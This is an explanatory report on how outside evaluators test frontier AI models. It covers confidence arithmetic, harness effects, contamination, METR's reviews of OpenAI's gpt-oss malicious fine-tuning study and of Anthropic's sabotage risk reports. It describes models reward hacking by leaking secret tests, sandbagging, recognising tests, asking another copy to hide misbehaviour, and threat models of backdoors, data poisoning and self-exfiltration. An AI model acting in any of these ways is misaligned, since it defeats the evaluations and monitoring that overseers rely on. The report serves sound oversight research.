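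Imagine that a tester gives a model ten independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The model might therefore succeed on about one attempt in four. At that rate, someone who tried three times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. If a single success would be dangerous, zero successes in ten attempts is quite weak evidence of safety.

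Additional failed attempts lower the bound slowly. After six failures, the number of runs METR gives each task, the bound is 39%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failures without a success. The same arithmetic applies to measuring high reliability. METR estimates in its January post that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its whole collection contains.

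METR can use only six runs per task because the curve combines results from all the tasks, short and long. But the conclusion then depends on the assumed shape of the curve, especially beyond the longest tasks, where there are no data to correct it.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent samples of the ability being measured. Ten attempts at one task mostly measure performance on that task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who chose one task from the third it always failed could run it a hundred times and wrongly conclude that the model could not do any work of that length. Trying ten different tasks once each would usually be more informative than trying one task ten times.

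### Errors that make a model look too weak

The direction of an error determines which conclusions it can undermine. If a model crosses a danger threshold despite a poor harness, a better harness would only strengthen the finding. But a poor harness may be the only reason a model stays below the threshold, so evaluators who want to show that a model is safe have to work much harder to rule out the errors in this group.

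Even a routine change of software can change the result. When METR replaced its own testing system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI developed, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this could be chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria in statistical tests. It suspects that Vivaria's harness suited these two models slightly better. Neither system was obviously bad, so differences of this size are probably common in evaluations where nobody makes the comparison.

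A budget that is too small is easier to detect than a weak setup, because the tester can increase the budget and see whether the score keeps rising. For its original tasks, METR gave models enough computing power that their performance levelled off. On AISI's cyber ranges, performance was still rising at the largest budget. METR's result can therefore serve as an estimate of ability under its harness, while AISI's is only a lower bound. To reduce the risk of a weak setup, OpenAI now asks outside teams that test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, the product that many users work with.

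Refusals also lower scores. OpenAI recommends that testers without a helpful-only model report how many samples refusals affected. Readers can then check whether the refusals could change the conclusion. Astra's virology score was above the pass mark before any adjustment, so refusals could not change that result. On OpenAI's 60-question biology test, Astra fell above or below the experts depending on how refusals were counted.

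Faulty tasks are fairly common. In its January update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53 new or existing ones, for reasons that included confusing instructions and scoring errors. Such faults usually make a model fail unfairly, but some of these tasks were too easy to cheat on, which lets a model pass unfairly.

### Errors that make a model look too strong

A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the tasks or their answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen during training, or during the test if the model can search the web. External evaluators rarely have access to a developer's training data, so they have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

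METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Removing them barely changes the horizon for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the gap came from a few public research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on four of these, where Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. This raises the suspicion that Opus 4.6 had seen the problems in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good in general at problems that ask it to make something run faster or score higher.

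METR concluded that the successes seemed legitimate and that the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. This explanation seems the most likely, although it depends partly on trusting the developer. Using private tasks avoids the problem more reliably than any check done afterwards.

Reward hacking has become the more serious problem for METR, and it roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

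With GPT-5.6 Sol, the correction itself became the main source of uncertainty. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with such runs:

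| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows, since it did not try. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Leaving the runs out gave METR no data for several long tasks, so it had very little data for estimating the upper part of the curve. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

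It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on evidence from the developer, which an independent evaluation is meant to avoid. A suite that is harder for models to cheat on would have helped more than additional runs.

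METR notes that the amount of cheating can also depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions. Testers could probably reduce cheating by stating the rules more clearly. That would give them a more accurate measure of ability, but they would learn less about what the model does when the rules are ambiguous.

Finally, a test can overstate a model's ability even without cheating, because tasks that a computer can score are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", for example whether the environment changes while the model works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In later work, METR also found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. Developers train models extensively on automatically scored tasks, so this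 gap may persist even as the scores rise.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model that understands the purpose of a test might fail it deliberately. To look for such sandbagging, testers need to give the model a reason to do badly and then see whether its score falls.

Apollo Research ran this kind of test on GPT-5.5. It gave the model scenarios indicating that a high score might lead the developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one set of questions and 99.6% on another sandbagging task.

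The model's chain of thought made this result harder to interpret. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The model seems to have recognised the test from the incentive itself. A model that suspects it is being tested has a good reason to behave well, whatever it would do if it believed the consequences were real.

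The model scored 100% on two of the variants, so it also answered correctly in any samples of those variants where it showed no sign of recognising the test. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. The test therefore gives reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag every time it has an obvious motive, but much weaker evidence that it does not sandbag selectively.

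The same doubt affects ordinary capability tests. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about METR's test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nonetheless found it reassuring that this behaviour was so overt. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misconduct, the monitoring would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

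This argument holds only while models are bad at hiding what they do. METR acknowledges this and says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because training might have taught them to avoid detection rather than to be more honest. METR believes that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

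## Reviews of a lab's evaluation methods

When outside teams lack the means to run a test, a developer may ask for a methodology review instead. OpenAI asked for one in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, and both OpenAI and METR, one of the reviewers, published accounts of it.

### What reviewers receive and check

A reviewer works mainly from documents. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these may include the test specifications, the reasons for choosing the tests, the scoring rubrics and the statistical methods. Draft reports and transcripts of what the model did in each run are also useful.

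Information matters more to a reviewer than access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with more information about the model provided at each deeper level. A methodology review fits this scale poorly, since reviewers may need comprehensive information but hardly any access to the model. The paper also reports that outside evaluators often get limited information and little time. Both shortages are especially damaging for reviewers because they have no results of their own to rely on.

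Reviewers usually begin with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to break into a small, deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether such challenges measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Reviewers also look for gaps in coverage. A set of tests may check a model's factual knowledge but not its ability to plan several steps ahead, or it may be designed as if every user had the same level of skill.

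Scoring needs a separate check when answers are in free text. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used GPT-4o to grade one of its biology tests and o1-preview, an older reasoning model, to grade another. It compared o1-preview's marks with those of a biosecurity expert. A reviewer can ask how often o1-preview and the expert disagreed, and whether the disagreements tended to make the tested model look weaker.

The statistics may not support the conclusion even if the scoring is sound. One of the biology tests has 52 questions and an expert mark of 36.4%. If a model's true success rate were exactly equal to that mark, the margin of error on its score would be

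1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636 / 52) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points in either direction. A score of 30% would therefore be only weak evidence that the model is worse than the experts. The mark is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 experts.

The difficulty of a test has to suit the threshold it is meant to detect. If the test is too easy, models pass it long before they become dangerous, and if it is too hard, they may score zero when they could already help an attacker. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and o3 on five cyber ranges, and neither model solved any of them without hints. This is good evidence that they could not carry out such attacks alone, but because both models failed every range, the results could not show whether extra training had brought gpt-oss any closer.

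The Frontier Model Forum considers reviews most valuable early on, while the developer can still change the tests.

### What documents cannot show

Reviewers do not run the tests, so they can miss faults that appear only in the runs. For example, a description of the tasks would not have revealed the cheating that inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

Transcripts partly close this gap. A reviewer who reads them may notice that a model refused a question or copied an answer from a website. But the developer decides which transcripts to share, and no reviewer reads thousands of them in a few weeks. For the gpt-oss biology tests that allowed web browsing, OpenAI blocked sites that might contain the answers, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had staff check the flagged runs. A reviewer can judge whether this procedure is sensible, but can't tell from a description whether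 the list of blocked sites was complete.

Reviewers also cannot confirm from a document alone that a test environment is isolated; somebody has to test it. In August 2026 OpenAI described incidents in outside teams' cyber evaluations of its models and identified the testing conditions that had enabled them. It promised to review how it handles requests for internet access and how it sets expectations for isolation.

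### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Once people have downloaded the models, OpenAI cannot add safeguards to those copies or withdraw them. An attacker could also fine-tune the models to remove their refusals or make them better at dangerous tasks.

Testing only the released version of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, would have missed much of the risk, because an attacker could fine-tune it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, criticise earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. They instead tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because the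 model was far below High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Since attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, a finding of High would probably have stopped the release.

OpenAI played the role of an attacker, using a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, data from the relevant field and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The method used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the answers the trainer wants. One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability.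 Further training aimed to improve performance in each field. For biology this included web browsing and specialised material, and for cybersecurity it included 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

OpenAI compared the result with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. On the four internal biology tests that Wallace and colleagues report, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one percentage point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the two models performed about equally well on average.

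Cyber training raised the model's score slightly on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. The model had not refused these tasks before the training, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

An attacker could still try many times. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

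pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. When α is lower, retries help less because the model tends to fail again for the same reason. By extending the curve, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts, though they call this estimate naive. They point out that so many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

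OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, it was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. The newer models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI's claim that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss is based on its own tests.

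Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even though no single release adds much.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

### The terms of the review

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws, to examine the method. METR received an early draft of the research paper and a detailed description of the training data and tasks. It also received transcripts from o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had fine-tuned as a first trial of the method. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in an hour-long session, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

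The timing was good because OpenAI could still act on the reviewers' advice before it fine-tuned gpt-oss. But it also meant the reviewers were commenting on a trial run with a different model. METR later checked the published paper to see how OpenAI had responded.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and would either improve the elicitation of dangerous abilities or add evaluations. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

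The time limit excluded some of the most informative work. Researchers could hardly recruit novices, train them and run a laboratory trial in under three weeks, and OpenAI could not easily have retrained the model on the biology documents it had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring those documents might have made the model more capable. They have some evidence that the effect would be small, because gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had roughly twice as much biology-related training data. But a comparison of two different models is weaker evidence than retraining gpt-oss would have provided.

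The scope also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up may mean no harm, but someone with far fewer resources could then misuse the improved model. This route to misuse seems fairly realistic.

### What OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as high urgency. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth:

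| Type of recommendation | High urgency: implemented | All: implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR writes that OpenAI's model card shows 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than in METR's own table. But the card has no separate figure for METR. It reports that the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled high urgency. METR may have mistaken this 9 for the number of its own recommendations that were adopted. The difference may also come from METR's request for clear criteria for High, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly addressed.

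The totals are also slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, that would leave five for the other reviewers, yet if it made six of the 12 urgent ones, that would leave them six. OpenAI probably split or merged some items. By either organisation's count, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones.

Some of the changes made the study a harder test of the claim that gpt-oss was below High. METR asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In response, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. METR also asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability. The published paper includes results for a version trained only to stop refusing. OpenAI also stated more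 clearly what skills, data and computing power it assumed an attacker would have.

At least one correction made the models look weaker. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and it reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran every model. Reviewers cannot find every fault by reading documents, but they can point out tests the developer should examine more closely.

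The model card lists changes beyond METR's six urgent items, but does not attribute individual recommendations to SecureBio or Kang. OpenAI updated a virology test to SecureBio's final set of 322 questions. It explained who its experts were and how it had calculated their scores. It also tried a stronger harness for the cyber tests, in which the model proposes several next steps and picks the best. Wallace and colleagues tried this and other extra elicitation methods in cybersecurity, and none improved results by more than four percentage points.

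OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations, none of which is among METR's six. One of these recommendations was to use the stronger harness in all the evaluations. OpenAI expected little further gain from this, which is plausible for cybersecurity given the results there.

OpenAI's reasons for declining a second recommendation are less convincing. A reviewer had proposed measuring how much an open model helps an attacker who also has access to a stronger closed model. The attacker could use the closed model for every request it does not refuse and the open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the comparison would reveal little. That may be true of those questions, but it means the tests could not measure this risk, which still exists.

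The third recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because no other test provided the same information, so removing it would have left a major gap. It also said that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. Dropping the test would have greatly affected the case for releasing gpt-oss.

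### Why ProtocolQA carried so much weight

ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation. OpenAI rewrote 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions to require short written answers. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious error and the bad result that error produced, then asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the scores for comparison.

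METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because, of the four biology evaluations it looked at, this was the only one on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If o3 had passed this one too, it would have been much harder to argue that the model was below High, and OpenAI could no longer have used the comparison with o3 as reassurance about gpt-oss.

The model card and the paper together give the following expert marks:

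| Biology test | Expert mark | o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average expert) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, the kind learned mainly through practice | 63% (better than four in five experts) or 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two marks |
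| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert) or 54% | Below both marks |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (better than four in five experts) | Below |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether the models beat the experts depends on which mark is used. METR's count of three passes for o3 fits the 63% mark, but the 80% mark would give only two. It is also unclear what the higher mark for ProtocolQA represents, because OpenAI's model card calls 54% the consensus of the experts, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile, the level that one expert in five exceeds. OpenAI had listed clearer expert baselines among the improvements it made after the review, but here the improvement was incomplete.

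For ProtocolQA the ambiguity matters less, because every model scored below even the median expert. The result is also more convincing because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss specifically to find errors in laboratory procedures. That training may have been weakened by its use of exercises written by o3, which is worse than experts at this task. But inserting an error is easier than finding one, so the exercises may still have been useful.

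Relying on a single test was risky, particularly because its procedures are online and models might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore added the 52-question TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories that were not available online, then invented realistic mistakes, such as preparing a tissue sample badly. Both models scored below the expert mark on this test too.

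TroubleshootingBench may be the most useful result of the review, because the finding no longer depended on one test with known flaws and OpenAI could use the new test for later models. But both tests measure the same skill, so they can show that the models are still poor at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but not whether this weakness would prevent a novice from making a biological weapon.

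### The undisclosed threshold

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High capability in biology because it was roughly as capable as o3 or less so, and o3 was below High. Outside reviewers had examined the method behind the comparison, but they had to accept OpenAI's classification of o3.

This matters because o3 was probably close to the threshold. METR says so, and OpenAI had written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If OpenAI had placed the threshold slightly too high, both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss could have belonged above it.

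METR's sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI state and justify clear criteria for High. For example, it wanted to know which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI explained why it included ProtocolQA, but said it decides through a holistic process that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

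Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it afterwards to get the answer they want. Outsiders can rely on this only if they can check it. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests appear, and suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

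OpenAI could publish its thresholds and still depart from them, as long as it explained why, so that outsiders could judge the explanation. There is a reasonable argument for leaving this room for judgement. The earlier version of ProtocolQA exaggerated what models could do, and under a mechanical rule, OpenAI would have treated those scores as sound.

Without the criteria, the reviewers can only guess at how OpenAI combines the results. By METR's count, o3 would have qualified as High if a model had to beat the experts on most of the tests, but not if it had to beat them on all of them. OpenAI did not rate o3 High, so it can't be using the first, more cautious rule, but its actual rule may be neither of these. The reviewers therefore could not certify that gpt-oss was below High, however good the fine-tuning study was. METR was asked to judge only whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds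 were clear, not whether they were valid.

The cyber threshold has a similar problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the definition of High vague and objects that it requires a model to automate cyber operations, although models might greatly increase human attackers' capabilities long before they can do so. This mattered less for gpt-oss in cyber than in biology, because neither gpt-oss nor o3 could solve any of the cyber ranges without hints.

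OpenAI has since published more, including the pass marks for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests. It treated Astra as High after the model passed three of four tests, although it had placed o3 below High with the same count in 2025. The tests and pass marks changed between the two decisions, so they do not necessarily conflict. But readers still can't tell from the pass marks how many tests a model has to pass to be treated as High.

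OpenAI can handle this uncertainty for a model that runs on its own servers by treating a doubtful case as High and adding safeguards. By August 2026 it was treating GPT-5.6 Sol and the related GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.6 August update*. This approach doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards, so the decision to release depends much more on where the threshold lies.

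## Reviews of a lab's whole risk argument

The gpt-oss reviewers could not check OpenAI's last step, which was drawing a conclusion about risk from the test results. In a holistic review, outsiders examine that step as well. They start from the developer's conclusion, usually that a certain risk is low, and work back through the claims behind it. For each claim, they ask whether the evidence supports it and whether the next step in the argument follows from it.

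Outsiders can review a developer's risk argument only if the developer has written one down in a form they can examine. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic attempted such an argument in 2025, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

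Anthropic considered nine ways in which this might happen. The model might, for example, plant a back door in code, poison the training data of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that each of these contributed little risk, relying heavily on three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
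- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 16 claims from this argument and gives each separate ratings for whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR could base the last rating on evidence from any source, so it could accept a claim while faulting Anthropic's argument for it.

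METR also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the developer's conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to change it.

### The faults reviewers look for

METR raises several kinds of objection in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. Most of these examples come from the pilot review, and the last comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

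- Some evidence has little bearing on the claim. Anthropic pointed out that simple attacks could still trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules, and took this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR considered the two largely unrelated.
- A claim can be too vague to test. METR wanted Anthropic to specify how complex a task had to be before Opus 4 could no longer hide its reasoning, perhaps by giving the length of the task.
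- A check may be too easy to pass. Anthropic's auditors had detected the odd behaviour of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. But the behaviour was common and easy to trigger, so this success reveals little about whether an audit would find a rare or subtle problem.
- Developers sometimes count silence as evidence. If a company reports no concerning incidents, this means little unless it has looked for them and kept records.
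- The argument may depend on a guess about what a misaligned model would want. Anthropic thought that such a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less. METR replied that the model might prefer to avoid attention and wait for a better opportunity.
- The conclusion may cover more than the evidence does. Anthropic used AI research as a stand-in for research in other dangerous fields, without arguing that models would automate AI research first.

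METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Without this, readers who find a fault may not know whether it affects the conclusion.

### The pilot review

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and finished in late October. Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft of the report and a review by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also saw sample data from alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold.

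METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that training had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception in its chain of thought. A model trained that way might keep deceiving people but stop writing about it.

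Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Tests of the finished model would probably not have revealed this.

METR had more trouble checking Anthropic's answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic called for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. For many other claims, the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. That may have been reasonable in a voluntary pilot, but a developer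 that wanted to mislead its reviewers probably could have.

The main disagreement concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with deceptive motives would have to work out how to hide them, and that it could hardly do this without leaving signs in its chain of thought. METR objected that training might teach a model not to write such thoughts down, even if the model never planned to conceal them. The model might also learn to recognise a test without writing that it had done so, which would weaken the alignment tests that Anthropic cited as evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals. The same doubtful assumption therefore affected two of the three general claims, and reviewers could easily miss this if they looked at each test separately.

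METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the two that this objection affected. It accepted that the risk was very low, based on its experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. Even if the model had hidden goals, it was unlikely to make much progress toward them. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. It was concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

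### Accepting a conclusion without its proof

METR went further in its May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, the February 2026 Risk Report. That report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to show the limits of their ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

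The argument has four premises and a conclusion, which METR assessed as follows:

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's view |
| --- | --- |
| No employee in the survey believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold | Inaccurate as first reported |
| So Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI R&D | True, but the survey is not enough to show it |
| AI R&D is an early proxy for R&D in other dangerous fields | Probably true, but Anthropic gave no explicit argument |
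| A model that cannot fully automate R&D poses little risk of this kind | Uncertain |
| So the risk of a catastrophe is very low | True, but for reasons outside the report |

At first, five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative. The correct result was that 15 of the 16 employees put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and removed the objection from an updated version of its review.

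Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the result. METR treated this as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a more serious problem. Employees would have chosen the lowest option whether they thought the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher was 1% or 40%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have supported the claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

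The survey also had too few respondents to be a good guide to opinion in the company. If the 15 who answered were a random sample, as many as 18% of all staff could still have put the chance at 50% or more (1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18). METR classed the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right, because surveying 1,000 people with the same options would not have fixed the larger problem.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached a higher safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because its own randomised trials with software developers had shown that such judgments are unreliable.

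Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, AI would not have fully automated the work. Progress might still speed up enormously and bring the dangers that Anthropic was worried about.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields by itself, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also shared information privately, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

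This is consistent, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. But much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so METR's agreement in May does not show that Anthropic had good enough evidence in February. If a company uses a model only internally, there are also no months of uneventful public use to provide reassurance.

### The Frontier Risk Report

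In all these reviews, the developer chose what to argue and METR responded. METR made the argument itself in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how quickly it was improving. METR combined this material with the results of its own tests.

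The assessment covered the companies' use of AI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, rather than one model before its release. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

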